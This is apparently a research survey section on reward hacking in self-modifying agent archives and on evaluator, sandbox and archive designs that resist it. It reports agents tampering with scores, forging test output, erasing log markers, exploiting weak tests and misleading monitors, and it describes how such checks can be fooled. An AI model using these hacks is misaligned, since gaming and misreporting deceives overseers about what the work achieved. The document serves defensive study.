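Neither good nor poor transfer proves whether an agent cheated. To investigate whether an agent that cheated can still transfer well, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, had an AI agent search evolved agents' code for shortcuts, such as stored answers or rules that fit only one benchmark, and had a person check its proposals. They then disabled the shortcuts and scored the agents again. They also gave the starting agent as much computing as the evolved one used, to see how much of the gain came from extra attempts.

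This analysis covered 25 combinations of search method, model and benchmark, 21 of which had shown a statistically significant gain. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. At most, the remaining third or so was real improvement, since some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed. Shortcuts explained most of the gain on two benchmarks but little or none on SWE-bench, which fits the Darwin Gödel Machine's good transfer from that benchmark.

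On LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, 21 of the 35 questions used in the search included an option stating that another answer was correct but a stronger result was possible. That option was right every time. All three search methods found the pattern and wrote it into the agent code. The held-out questions had the same flaw, so the shortcut worked there too. With the smallest model, one evolved agent correctly answered all 53 held-out questions with this option but only 22 of the 71 without it. Without this breakdown, its overall score of 60% would have looked like successful transfer.

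Ding and colleagues also tested a safeguard similar to AIDE²'s private grade, choosing the final agent by its score on a separate, hidden set of tasks instead of the search tasks. This improved results on a third, unseen set in 10 of 16 cases and worsened them in the other six. Choosing by hidden tasks helps against a hack that depends on particular tasks, but not against one that also works on the hidden ones. A transfer test on a different benchmark, such as the move from SWE-bench to Polyglot, is stronger evidence because the two benchmarks are less likely to share a flaw.

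### Real gains alongside tampering

Even a perfect transfer result would not show that an agent's code is free of tampering. The best agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine did better on unseen tasks, yet the audit by Wang, Zhang and Shao found several suspected cases of tampering still active in their code. Both can be true because selecting an agent for its useful edits can also preserve tampering in its code.

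A private grade doesn't prevent this, because it also measures the agent as a whole. A useful edit can raise the grade more than a harmful one lowers it, and an edit that affects only an ungraded log doesn't lower it at all.

AIDE²'s final agent shows that code with no benefit can survive selection. One of its rules was meant to avoid choosing solutions with lucky high scores by penalising those far from the median of the best ones. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. The rule is harmless, but a harmful edit with no effect on the grade could have entered the lineage in the same way. They say they don't know which parts of the agent improve its performance and which may be unused leftovers.

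The kernel test also measured hacking in the solutions that agents produced for assigned tasks, while the audit covered changes to the agents' own code. An agent could write legitimate kernels while its code mislabelled the results, or write hacked kernels and record them accurately. The audit didn't include AIDE², so nobody knows whether tampering in the agents' own code fell along with the rate of hacked kernels.

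## How should the sandbox and evaluator be built?

A hidden score helps only if agents can't change how the system calculates it. In both AIDE² and the hallucination experiment, agents could edit part of the software that measured them.

### Protecting the computer and protecting the score

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, that limits what a program can do to the computer it runs on. It doesn't necessarily prevent the program from hacking its score. Node 114, for example, got full marks without leaving its sandbox.

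*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the mechanism that enforces a boundary from the policy that decides what a program may reach. Attacks on scores usually exploit the policy. In one benchmark task, for example, a program must work in both Python and C. The tests run the Python version first, in the same environment as the C version, so the Python code can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer. This attack needs only the access the benchmark already provides, so a stronger sandbox wouldn't stop it.

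The mechanism matters too, since in some 2026 incidents agents got out of evaluation sandboxes and into outside systems.

### What belongs outside the agents' reach

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives a simple rule for a research system whose agents can propose changes to their own code. Agents may edit whatever they could legitimately want to change, such as prompts, tools and memory. Anything that would let them change their own grade goes in a protected part, which Ganesan calls the kernel. The table applies this rule to an archive of self-modifying agents.

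| Component | Risk if variants can edit it | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and expected answers | A variant weakens the tests or copies the answers | Store them outside the variant's sandbox |
| Scoring code | A variant replaces its score with a fixed number | Run a clean copy in a separate process |
| Records of tool calls | A variant removes or invents evidence | Have a program outside the variant write them |
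| Parent selection | A variant favours its own descendants | Run it outside all variants |
| Archive database | A variant changes old scores or parent links | Let variants read it, but have a server make all changes |

The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) similarly recommends keeping tests and grading scripts in read-only storage outside the sandbox. It also recommends append-only logs, where new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed.

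The Infinity Machine's kernel controls everything in the table. It records tool calls itself and rejects any proposed edit that changes a kernel file by even one byte. But these safeguards have barely been tested on self-modification. In the published runs, the system tried only once to adopt a change to its own agent code, and the kernel rejected it because the change doubled the running cost.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela et al., 2026) gives a more detailed design for the database. Its agents write programs for assigned tasks and can look up any earlier program, but they can add records only through a few fixed tools on a server. The server itself determines which session each request came from. The database also keeps an agent's claims about which programs it built on separate from the platform's own record of which programs the agent retrieved.

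That second record would help investigators trace recombination, because a list of parents can leave out the variant that supplied a hack. But it can't prove that the agent used what it retrieved. The platform also reconstructs the record from the session transcript, and self-modifying agents might be able to edit the code that writes the transcript. If a system runs such agents, its server should log the requests directly.

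Taking parent selection away from agents may not make the search worse. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, compared two versions of their program search, EvoTrias, with three runs of each on two tasks. Fixed software chose the parents and the shared lessons in one version, and the agent chose them in the other. The version with fixed software got better scores on both tasks, 2.634 against 2.625 on circle packing and 0.760 against 0.639 on signal filtering. The agent's version also used 19% to 28% more tokens.

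AgentDiscover is evidence for letting agents control selection, since its agents choose what to build on and it outperformed several systems with fixed selection rules. But its agents aren't choosing among versions of themselves, so a bad choice mostly wastes effort. When variants choose which variants to build on, a bad selection rule can favor the lineage that uses it, and that lineage then keeps control of selection.

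Published descriptions of a boundary also need checking against the software. *CORAL* (2026), which describes another program search, states that agents can't access its grading code. But Ai and colleagues report that CORAL gives agents unrestricted tools and directs them to the evaluator's source code. A simple precaution is to have an agent try to read and edit every protected file before the search begins.

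### Grading code that may attack the grader

Even if agents can't edit the scoring code, the evaluator usually has to run code that they wrote. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several existing evaluators ran submitted programs in the same process that calculated the score. One program replaced a standard correlation function with one that returned a billion, and scored 200 million. Another printed a score of a billion and exited, and the evaluator accepted that score. The team now runs each program separately, takes only its proposed solution, and calculates the score in a process that never runs the program's code.

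Moving the tests to another container doesn't always prevent reward hacks. Houlamy and colleagues cite a study that did this and repeatedly strengthened the tests, but the strongest attacker still succeeded in 63% of attempts. The tests were still running together with the submitted code. SWE-bench has a similar weakness, since it tests each submission in a fresh container but reads the result from a log that the submission can influence. If a Darwin Gödel Machine agent evolved to add a forged test report to its submissions, its descendants could inherit that behavior.

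Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench to separate running a test from judging its result. In one task, an agent must extend a small programming language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2] returns every second letter.

1. When the agent stops, SplitBench copies only the files in the folders meant for its work.
2. It puts them in a fresh copy of the original environment, with no network access.
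3. A trusted program called the Oracle sends in the expression but keeps the expected answer, "ace".
4. A small adapter runs the agent's code on the expression and returns the result.
5. The Oracle compares the result with "ace". A crash, timeout or malformed reply counts as a failure.
6. SplitBench destroys the environment and starts a new one for the next test or group of tests.

The submitted code can take over the environment and even replace the adapter, but reporting "passed" has no effect on the result. To pass, the code must return the right value for an input that the agent didn't see while working.

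AI agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks and SplitBench accepted none, but Houlamy and colleagues approved a conversion only if it rejected its attacks.

A later test with new attacks is better evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass the converted tasks without solving them and completed 307 attempts, of which SplitBench rejected 243. The other 64 passed for these reasons:

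| Why the attempt passed | Number |
|---|---|
| The original tests were too weak | 47 |
| The answers were already public | 12 |
| The code returned the right values without the required feature | 3 |
| The conversion contained a mistake | 2 |
| SplitBench itself had a flaw | 0 |

The attacker had instructions not to escape its container or attack the network components, so this tested the grading design, not the sandbox. Most of the conversions from one benchmark still rely on the original test runner's report of whether existing features work, so an agent could hide that it had broken one, though it couldn't fake the new feature that way.

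Weak tests affected at least 34 of the 180 tasks. One task was to count the tokens in a dataset, but its test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in a file. The attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. Ganesan had a similar problem in a contest to build the smallest neural network that could add. Agents turned four of the network's five parameters into constants in the code. The scorer didn't count constants, so it counted only one parameter.

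Ganesan now checks each new scorer against solutions known to be right or wrong and has a separate agent try to fool it. In one run, these checks missed that an agent had written a score that was higher for worse solutions.

### Redesigning the hallucination experiment

In the original experiment, the agent code ran the tools and wrote the log, and node 114 removed the markers from that log. Suppose the experiment worked like this instead:

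1. The agent code sends each tool request to a tool runner, a separate program outside the agent's container.
2. The runner carries out the request in the agent's workspace, returns the result, and records both in a log that agents can't edit. It knows which container sent the request, so it adds the variant's number itself.
3. Every prompt and reply passes through a relay, also outside the container, which keeps copies. SplitBench has a relay like this, and only the relay holds the key for reaching the model.
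4. After the task, the evaluator looks for tool results in the model's replies and checks each one against the runner's log. A result with no matching entry counts as invented, and a missing log means a score of zero.

Node 114's edit would now change only the agent's private copy of the log. If the model invented a test run, the relay would still have the invented text, and the runner's log would have no matching entry. The edit wouldn't raise the score, so the search wouldn't favour it. It might still survive in an agent that also had a useful edit, but it would no longer hide anything from the evaluator.

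Like the original check, the new design could miss a plain statement that the tests had passed. A language model could look for such statements, but the search over agents would then favour whatever wording the model missed.

A real tool call can also produce a worthless result. An agent could run a command that prints "6 tests passed", or replace the testing program in its workspace with one that always reports success. The runner would accurately record the command and its output, but the evaluator would have to run the tests itself on a clean copy to find out whether they pass. If agents earn points for using tools in every call to the model, they can also earn those points by running pointless commands.

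Agent code might also run commands inside its own container without going through the runner. The evaluator would then treat a real result as invented and lower the score, so the agent would gain nothing, but the log would be incomplete.

Finally, the evaluator should fairly score repairs like node 96's, which deleted invented tool use from the model's text. If it penalised every invention in the raw replies, that repair would get no credit. But the relay also has a copy of each later prompt, so the evaluator could check whether an invented result had gone back to the model as if it were real. Node 96 would get credit for preventing that, and node 114 would not.

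### What each lock blocks, and what it costs

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures the effect of separate protections on agents doing three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The agents could edit the code that trained and evaluated their models. Atinafu and Cohen looked for two kinds of cheating, tampering with the evaluator and reading test data during training, and they call the second leakage.

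The experiments tested two protections, separately and together. One calculated the score with a clean copy of the evaluator stored elsewhere, so agents' edits to their own copy didn't affect it. The other blocked access to test data during training. The table shows results for scripts that always tried both to edit the evaluator and to read the test data, and for ordinary agents told only to improve the score.

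| Protection | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean evaluator | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No test data during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped one kind of cheating and had no effect on the other. This follows largely from the design, since an edit to an unused copy of the evaluator can't change the score. We learn more from the ordinary agents, which tried to change the evaluator in half of their runs and never tried to read the test data.

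The 50% figure may not apply to other agents. It was the same for both language models, and the runs were split evenly between two agent designs. We would see exactly this result if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did, but Atinafu and Cohen don't report results for each design separately. The models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, were also much weaker than those in current self-improving systems.

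For ordinary agents, the clean evaluator increased the median running time by about 25% to 31%. Blocking test data alone added a few percent. When a control agent made no edits, both protections together added about 2%. A 25% increase would be noticeable in a search that spends weeks on evaluation, but a single hacked parent could waste far more time.

Atinafu and Cohen logged file access from inside the monitored program, which they acknowledge can miss files opened by a separate process. A self-modifying agent with a shell can easily start such a process, so the operating system needs to control and log the agent's file access.

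### Checks for evolved programs

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends several checks that require few resources. Earlier cases show what some of them can and can't catch.

**Rejecting forbidden operations.** The evaluator scans a program's structure for Python features such as `os`, `inspect`, `eval` and `exec`, and gives the program no score if it finds any. This blocks some easy ways to reach the evaluator, but the program that redefined the length of a list needed none of these features. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also tried a keyword blocklist to keep programs away from hidden data, and it failed because a program can build a file path indirectly. The list would have to be much shorter for self-modifying agents, because they need to run commands and edit files.

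**The evaluator should check that locked code is unchanged.** AlphaEvolve users mark the part of a program that may evolve, and the evaluator can compare everything else with the original. In the 1,500-iteration KV cache run, this check would have rejected the program that rewrote the locked selection function. It wouldn't have helped in the shorter runs, where the model was allowed to edit that function.

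The evaluator should run each program twice on the same input. If the outputs differ, the program may be relying on luck. A hack that works every time will still pass this check.

The evaluator should check running time, because a program that finishes in microseconds may have a stored answer. The check could also expose a GPU kernel that does nothing, although a program can add a delay to avoid detection.

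Google Cloud also recommends fixing random seeds, so that every evaluation uses the same random choices, and checking the winners on held-out data at the end. Fixed seeds make scores comparable, but a long search can overfit to the test cases. SplitBench instead draws random inputs from a seed that the operator chooses for each run and keeps secret. An archive could use one secret seed to score all the variants in a round, then change the seed and rescore any variants that will continue to serve as parents.

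### Can monitors catch what gets through?

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting hacks: held-out tests, a detector for changes to the test files, and language models that judged the submitted code. The study gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, a visible set of tests, and the ability to edit the test files.

The judges were best at detecting reward hacks. Gabor and colleagues identified 12 hacks among 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. As a judge, GPT-5 missed two of them and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Four of these five errors involved problems with faulty or overly strict tests, where it was debatable what counted as a hack.

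Hidden tests were less reliable. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts passed all the visible and hidden tests. Some hacks failed the visible tests, so looking only at successful programs would have missed them.

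The file detector found one agent that had changed the test program and five that had deleted it after finishing. The agent that changed it had still submitted a correct solution. File checks take little compute and should catch direct edits, but they can't detect answers hidden in the solution.

Gabor and colleagues reviewed only 27 flagged or suspicious submissions by hand, so they may have missed hacks that none of their methods detected. The problems they used were also short, and they note that the ImpossibleBench study found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench, which has larger codebases. They also cite a monitor from the evaluation group METR that missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs by GPT-5. At those error rates, a monitor would catch 15 of the 18 and raise about 35 false alarms, so only about 30% of its flags would be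 correct.

A missed hack can do lasting damage in an archive, since Wang and colleagues found that tampering often persists in the best agent's lineage. Houlamy and colleagues suggest using monitors to help people investigate, not to change scores automatically. An agent writes much of the transcript that a monitor reads, so it could mislead the monitor, and a search would favour variants that did.

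### How much should agents see?

Agents need feedback to improve, but detailed feedback can show them how to cheat. Ai and colleagues measured this trade-off on the signal-filtering task, where programs remove noise from signals. They ran three search systems with and without access to the evaluator's source code, then tested the resulting programs on the original signals and on new kinds of signal and noise. Each figure covers three runs.

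| Search system | Original, code hidden | Original, code visible | New kinds, code hidden | New kinds, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.664 | 0.793 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, four agents | 0.708 | 0.789 | 0.731 | 0.711 |
| EvoTrias | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.741 | 0.721 |

Seeing the evaluator's source code raised scores on the original signals by an average of 0.093, but on new kinds of signal by only 0.009. On the new signals, the single CORAL agent improved, while the other two systems got slightly worse. The code revealed both the scoring rule, which can help an agent understand the task, and the exact test signals, which a program can fit.

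The scores may not measure filtering well. Farahbakhsh and colleagues examined an evaluator for a task of the same name and found that it rewarded overly smooth outputs and gave the true signal a score of only 0.727. If Ai and colleagues used the same scoring rule, all three systems that saw the code beat a perfect answer on the original signals.

These results favour explaining the scoring rule while hiding the test cases. EvoTrias does this by giving agents the objective, constraints and time limits, then returning only whether a program is valid and how it scored. A self-modifying agent may need more than that to understand why it failed. The evaluator could show it full logs and tests for some tasks, and use other tasks to choose which variants become parents. The Darwin Gödel Machine didn't separate the two sets of tasks, since the model that proposed improvements saw the private tests.

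Hiding the evaluator's code gives limited protection by itself. In the attacks on SplitBench, 25% of completed attempts succeeded when the attacker could read the grading code, compared with 16% when it had only a general description. The attacker's own safety restrictions stopped more attempts in the second group, so the comparison isn't exact. SplitBench assumes that agents may learn how grading works and relies on hiding only the expected answers, any unreleased tests and the random seed.

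Even ordinary error messages can reveal hidden data. One of AgentDiscover's tasks was to balance a computing workload without seeing the next one. The evaluator returned whatever a program printed, and it replayed the same workloads every time. Programs printed their inputs, and later programs stored answers based on those inputs, which raised the best score from 0.153 to 0.201. No single program had to both print the inputs and use them, because the archive carried the information from one program to the next.

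Farahbakhsh and colleagues responded by withholding the official evaluation's printed output and error messages from agents. Agents can still debug their programs in their own sandboxes using public data. An evaluator can also return a general category of failure, as the system in *Frontis-MA1* does when it distinguishes a runtime error from a timeout or a missing submission. The agent then knows where to start looking without seeing the contents of a hidden test.

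## What should an archive do with a hacked variant?

Even a careful evaluator will sometimes give a hacked variant a high score, and the search may have built on that variant before anyone notices. Suppose agent A solves 20% of its tasks. Its child B adds a hack that inflates the recorded score by 30 points, so B scores 50% but still solves only 20%. B's child C adds a better tool for searching files, and C's child D adds a way to retry failed attempts. C and D both inherit the hack, so D scores 65% but solves only 35%.

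| Response | What happens | What the search loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B | B's code and results disappear, while C and D can still become parents | Evidence that would help find the hack in C and D |
| Quarantine B | B stays on record but can't become a parent, while C and D still can | Little, but the hack survives |
| Bar the clade | B, C and D stay on record, but none can become a parent | The search tool and the retries |
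| Return to the last clean ancestor | The search starts again from A | The search tool, the retries and the time spent on them |
| Remove the edit and retest | A reviewer takes the hack out of D and scores the result | The cost of the repair, and any feature that depended on the hack |

Deleting a variant can achieve little if others have the same hack. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports a scheduling task in which programs could score well while skipping part of the work. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, so deleting the top one would only have put another program with that exploit in first place. In three runs, every program in the upper part of the archive used the exploit, and the researchers dropped those runs from their results.

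Quarantine keeps the evidence, but besides excluding B from parent selection, it has to keep B's code and notes from the models that write edits. Otherwise, they may copy the hack into a clean lineage. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, two quarantined children that can still edit code would also cut A's selection weight to a third, although neither is any use to the search. Leaving them out of the count of A's children restores A's weight.

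Barring a hacked variant and all its descendants is the surest way to stop inheritance, but it also excludes the most agents if flags are common. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations had at least one finding. If findings were independent across iterations, only about 5% of lineages three modifications long would have none. Some of the best agents from that system and from HyperAgents had findings dating from the first ten iterations, so a strict rule would have cut off those lineages almost at the start. Other lineages might have produced equally good agents, but few would have remained.

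Going back to A doesn't guarantee that the search will find the file tool again. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that small changes early in an open-ended search can greatly change its course. An archive can at least let unrelated branches continue while one restarts, whereas a system with a single lineage has to discard everything after the point it returns to.

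Removing only the tampering edit preserves the most work, and software can do it automatically for files that should never change. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a system that restores protected files from a stored copy. When its developers turned this off, along with the container that isolated each evaluation, the agent immediately targeted the scoring script, and the reported scores were 100% on every measure. But code that agents are supposed to rewrite has no correct copy to restore, so a reviewer has to decide which lines to remove from D, and the retry feature may by then depend on them. Starting from A and adding the file tool and the retries may be safer, because the reviewer then chooses what to add instead of having to find everything that should be removed.

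### Testing parts before reusing them

A feature that worked in D may not work in A, so each one needs its own test. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBank*, describe a system that keeps a bank of improved agents, sorted by which part of the agent code changed and which fault the change was meant to fix. A separate model can combine changes from different places in the bank. Before a new agent can enter, it goes through these checks on a sample of tasks:

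1. The evaluation must have produced complete results. The system repairs and retries crashed runs instead of counting them as failures.
2. The new code must have run at least once.
3. The new agent must beat its parent by more than chance would explain.
4. An agent that passes is tested on all the training tasks, and it gets a place if that place is empty or it outscores the occupant.

For the third check, let δᵢ be the new agent's average score on task i minus its parent's, let Δ be the mean of these differences over n tasks, and let σ be their standard deviation. The new agent passes if Δ is positive and

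z = Δ / (σ / √n) ≥ 1.96.

A useless change has about a 2.5% chance of passing, so a search that proposed 40 useless changes would let in one on average.

When Luo and colleagues removed the third check in a test on command-line tasks, two agents whose gains were indistinguishable from noise entered the bank. One of them contained new code that had never run. When they also removed a confirmation step, three agents with such gains entered. These agents later served as parents. The final agent was no worse without the third check and 1.6 points worse without both steps, but the search ran to its limit of 20 rounds, compared with 10 for the full system. On this one benchmark, the checks mainly reduced wasted effort.

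These checks don't defend against hacks. A hack that reliably adds 30 points would easily pass the significance test. The second check also relies on a signal sent by the new code, much as the hallucination experiment relied on markers written by the agent. Luo and colleagues do allow for evaluation code to be kept in a part of the system that the search can't edit, which blocks the most direct tampering. Features rescued from a hacked lineage would still need to be inspected separately for hacks.

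### Vesper's check

The choice between these responses is much easier if the hacked variant has no children yet. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a program search that tries to catch hacked programs before they have children. After a program passes evaluation, a second agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that it flags as exploits can't become parents.

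The researchers tested Vesper on a geometry problem: fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve's result was 2.6358. Each version of Vesper had two runs of up to 40 million tokens each, and the table gives the best valid score from the two. After the runs without the check, the researchers discarded every score above 3, since no real solution could score that high.

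| Model writing the programs | Could search past attempts | Programs flagged | Best score with the check | Best score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The check clearly kept absurd results out. Without it, the stronger model's runs reported best scores above ten billion. Ishibashi and colleagues also write that the check improved the stronger model's results, but their table doesn't support this. When the impossible scores are excluded, the runs with the check tied in one comparison and scored lower in three.

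One reason is that the check used part of the token budget, and the stronger model wrote about a quarter fewer programs with it. The problem also left little room for improvement, because several versions had already matched or slightly passed AlphaEvolve.

It is still surprising that the unchecked runs did so well. Each of Vesper's five islands holds at most five programs, and 70% of parent choices come from the top fifth, which on a full island is one program. A hack that scored ten billion should have become the parent most of the time. Perhaps the hacks appeared late, or some islands stayed clean, or the agents dropped the hack when they edited the program. The paper doesn't trace the lineages, so the reason is unclear.

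The paper's other conclusion, that more capable models hack more, rests on two models. The weaker model also checked all the programs, including its own. Its unchecked runs had no impossible scores, so it probably wasn't hacking blatantly, but as the checker it could have missed subtler hacks. Nobody measured how many of the flagged programs were hacks.

### When the screen makes mistakes

Suppose an archive holds 100 variants, 20 of them tampered with, and a screen catches 75% of tampering and wrongly flags 6% of honest variants. The screen would catch 15 of the tampered variants, miss five, and bar about five of the 80 honest ones. These illustrative rates are close to what one auditor achieved on planted edits, but its accuracy on real ones is unknown.

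That leaves about 80 eligible variants, of which 6% are tampered with, down from 20%. But if the tampering raises scores, the five tampered variants that remain will get far more than 6% of the children. If the hacked variants have recorded scores of 0.5, the honest ones have 0.2, and none has children yet, the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would give the hacked variants 73% of parent draws before the screen and 41% after it.

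Running the same screen again may not help, since it could miss the same hacks each time. The money may be better spent on screening every variant cheaply, then inspecting a variant more thoroughly when the search is about to make it a parent. Many variants never have children, so this avoids expensive checks on code that nothing will inherit. Sheth and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which simple monitors check every output and pass doubtful cases to more capable or costly supervisors.

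False alarms matter more if each one bars a whole clade. A lineage of ten honest modifications, each with a 6% chance of being wrongly flagged, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. This is a good reason to treat a flag differently from a confirmed hack. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on training a language model for command-line work, describes a policy of excluding confirmed hacks from training data, with the option of setting suspicious cases aside for review. An archive could suspend a flagged variant and its descendants, then release them if a reviewer found nothing wrong.

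### Records for tracing a hack

All of these responses need good records, and the most basic record is a list of each variant's parents. If variants can borrow from each other, the list has to include every source. *Frontis-MA1* describes a search that counts a program as another's child if it came from an ordinary edit of that program or from a crossover that included it. A search that shows models examples or shared notes should also log what each model was shown. A variant that was only shown a hack may have copied it and needs inspecting, but excluding every variant that was ever shown one could soon empty the archive.

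The second record is the exact code change at each step. It lets a reviewer find where a hack entered, check which descendants still have it, and separate it from useful edits. Zhang and colleagues kept these changes for the Darwin Gödel Machine's whole archive, along with the prompts and settings.

It also helps if an archive can prove that the stored code is the code someone reviewed. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that changes its own code through reviewed edits. The system computes a fingerprint of each proposed change before review and checks it again before accepting the change. Any further edit cancels the review. An archive could use the same method to confirm that a variant's score belongs to the code filed under its name.

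Third, the archive should record each score with the version of the evaluator that produced it. Otherwise a score of 0.5 from before a patch looks the same as a score of 0.5 from after it.

The last record is the raw results, meaning the solutions, test outputs and logs behind each score. Razzhigaev and colleagues kept full records of 445 attempts at command-line tasks and later found that one had used a shortcut to pass a weak test. Removing it lowered the score from 86.97% to 86.74% and didn't require repeating the other 444. In the scheduling task with 69 copies of one exploit, the researchers had to run programs again to find out which ones had completed the whole task. They note that storing one more number per program, the share of the task it covered, would have made the reruns unnecessary.

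### Rescoring after a patch

Fixing the evaluator stops new variants from raising their scores with a hack, but it doesn't change the scores already in the archive. In the example above, suppose a reviewer removes the hack from D and the patched evaluator gives the repaired version its true score of 35%. The old D still has a recorded score of 65%. If neither has children, the old D is about 4.5 times as likely to become the next parent, and the repair looks like a 30-point drop in performance.

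The unsafe programs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied remained selected for the same reason. A patch can also make old variants look weaker than they are, which may have happened when AIDE²'s agent repaired a scoring script partway through a run.

Searches that credit a variant with its descendants' results also need to correct the scores of a hacked variant's ancestors. If D's false passes count towards A's total, barring D leaves A overrated. The search in *Frontis-MA1* recalculates parents' fitness each time it adds a program, and a system could do the same whenever it corrects a score.

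Repeating the old evaluation is not enough to expose a hack. In a network-planning task called Cloudcast, the evaluator calculated each plan's cost from data that the program submitted, so a program could understate the cost. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* notes that rerunning such a program gives the same false result, so the researchers had to compare the submitted network with the real one.

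Rescoring everything would be expensive for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its SWE-bench run made 80 agents, and 51.3% of them, about 41, could still edit code. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 tasks costs $350, so retesting all 41 would cost roughly $14,000, compared with about $22,000 for the whole original run. Repeating the 140 extra tasks given to the strongest agents would add about $800 for each of them. On Polyglot, where 60 tasks cost only $5 with a cheaper model, testing 41 agents would cost about $200.

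These estimates cover running the language models that do the tasks, so if the patch affects only the grading, the evaluator can regrade saved solutions for just the price of running the tests. That isn't possible if the new evaluator needs evidence that nobody recorded. For example, rescoring the hallucination experiment with a separate log of tool calls would require the agents to redo their tasks. At SWE-bench prices, this might cost about $18 per agent for three tasks.

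If money is short, it makes sense to first recheck the highest scorers and any variant about to become a parent, because an inflated score does the most damage there. After a patch that raises scores, the low scorers need rechecking too.

### Keeping hacks as tests

Quarantined hacks can also be used to test the next evaluator. Programmers routinely keep a test for each bug they fix, so that they notice if it comes back. Researchers could likewise run an archive's known hacks through every new version of the evaluator and check that none scores higher than its real ability deserves. Node 114 would be a good test of a redesigned hallucination check, because it should no longer get full marks. Node 96 should be included too, to make sure the new check still gives credit for a partial solution.

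*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), another report on training a language model, describes a more active version. Its developers had a "hack agent" attack their training tasks with known exploits and look for new ones. They fixed whatever it found and reran it on the updated tasks until none of its attacks succeeded. Each updated task must therefore at least withstand the known exploits, though a stronger attacker might find others.

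Lange and colleagues have already published examples of GPU kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with misleading speedups. Anyone building a new benchmark for programs that write GPU code can test it against these kernels.

Agents must not be able to read the collection. Models often copy hacks that they see, so a variant with access could learn from the working exploits. An evaluator can also overfit to old hacks, rejecting the exact code in the collection but accepting a slightly different version.

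### Control and creativity

How strict an archive should be depends partly on a disagreement that predates these systems. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that open-ended search is both useful and hard to control because the designer sets only the conditions for the search, not what it produces. The designer's role is therefore more like regulating an economy than engineering a product.

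Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and what they may tell each other. The first society may discover new weapons along with the technology, while the second may never develop the technology at all. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the right balance, and say they can offer few confident recommendations.

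Sheth and colleagues take a firmer position, arguing that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle" in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an agent platform whose registry of add-ons grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. Growth outpaced safety work in this case, but that doesn't show the trade-off is unavoidable. They suggest accepting more risk in art or games than in medicine or robotics, and letting people filter which results the search builds on, but they don't want to restrict open-ended search in general.

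For reward hacks, the conflict is probably milder than the triangle implies. An archive whose top 69 programs share one exploit is neither safe nor creative, and removing the exploit would let the search try something else. The conflict is real when a response also removes legitimate work, as barring a clade does, or when a screen wrongly rejects an unusual idea as a cheat. A low score is no reason to discard a variant, since weak variants can lead to strong ones, but a hacked variant has a high score that doesn't reflect its ability. Correcting that score and keeping the variant's legitimate features sacrifices very little creativity.

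Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark to measure the trade-off. A MAP-Elites search would have to find good solutions in a list of wanted cells without ever finding a high-scoring solution in a list of unwanted ones. The benchmark suits known dangers better than reward hacks, because nobody can list in advance the cells an unknown hack will occupy.

Another of their proposals, which is easier to apply here, is to run a search for a while, then split it into copies that continue with different random choices, and see how far the copies diverge. Researchers could split an archive just after finding a hack, respond to the hack differently in each group of copies, and compare how the final agents perform on held-out tasks and whether they retain traces of the hack. No published study appears to have done this. Polyglot would be a practical place to start because its testing costs are low.
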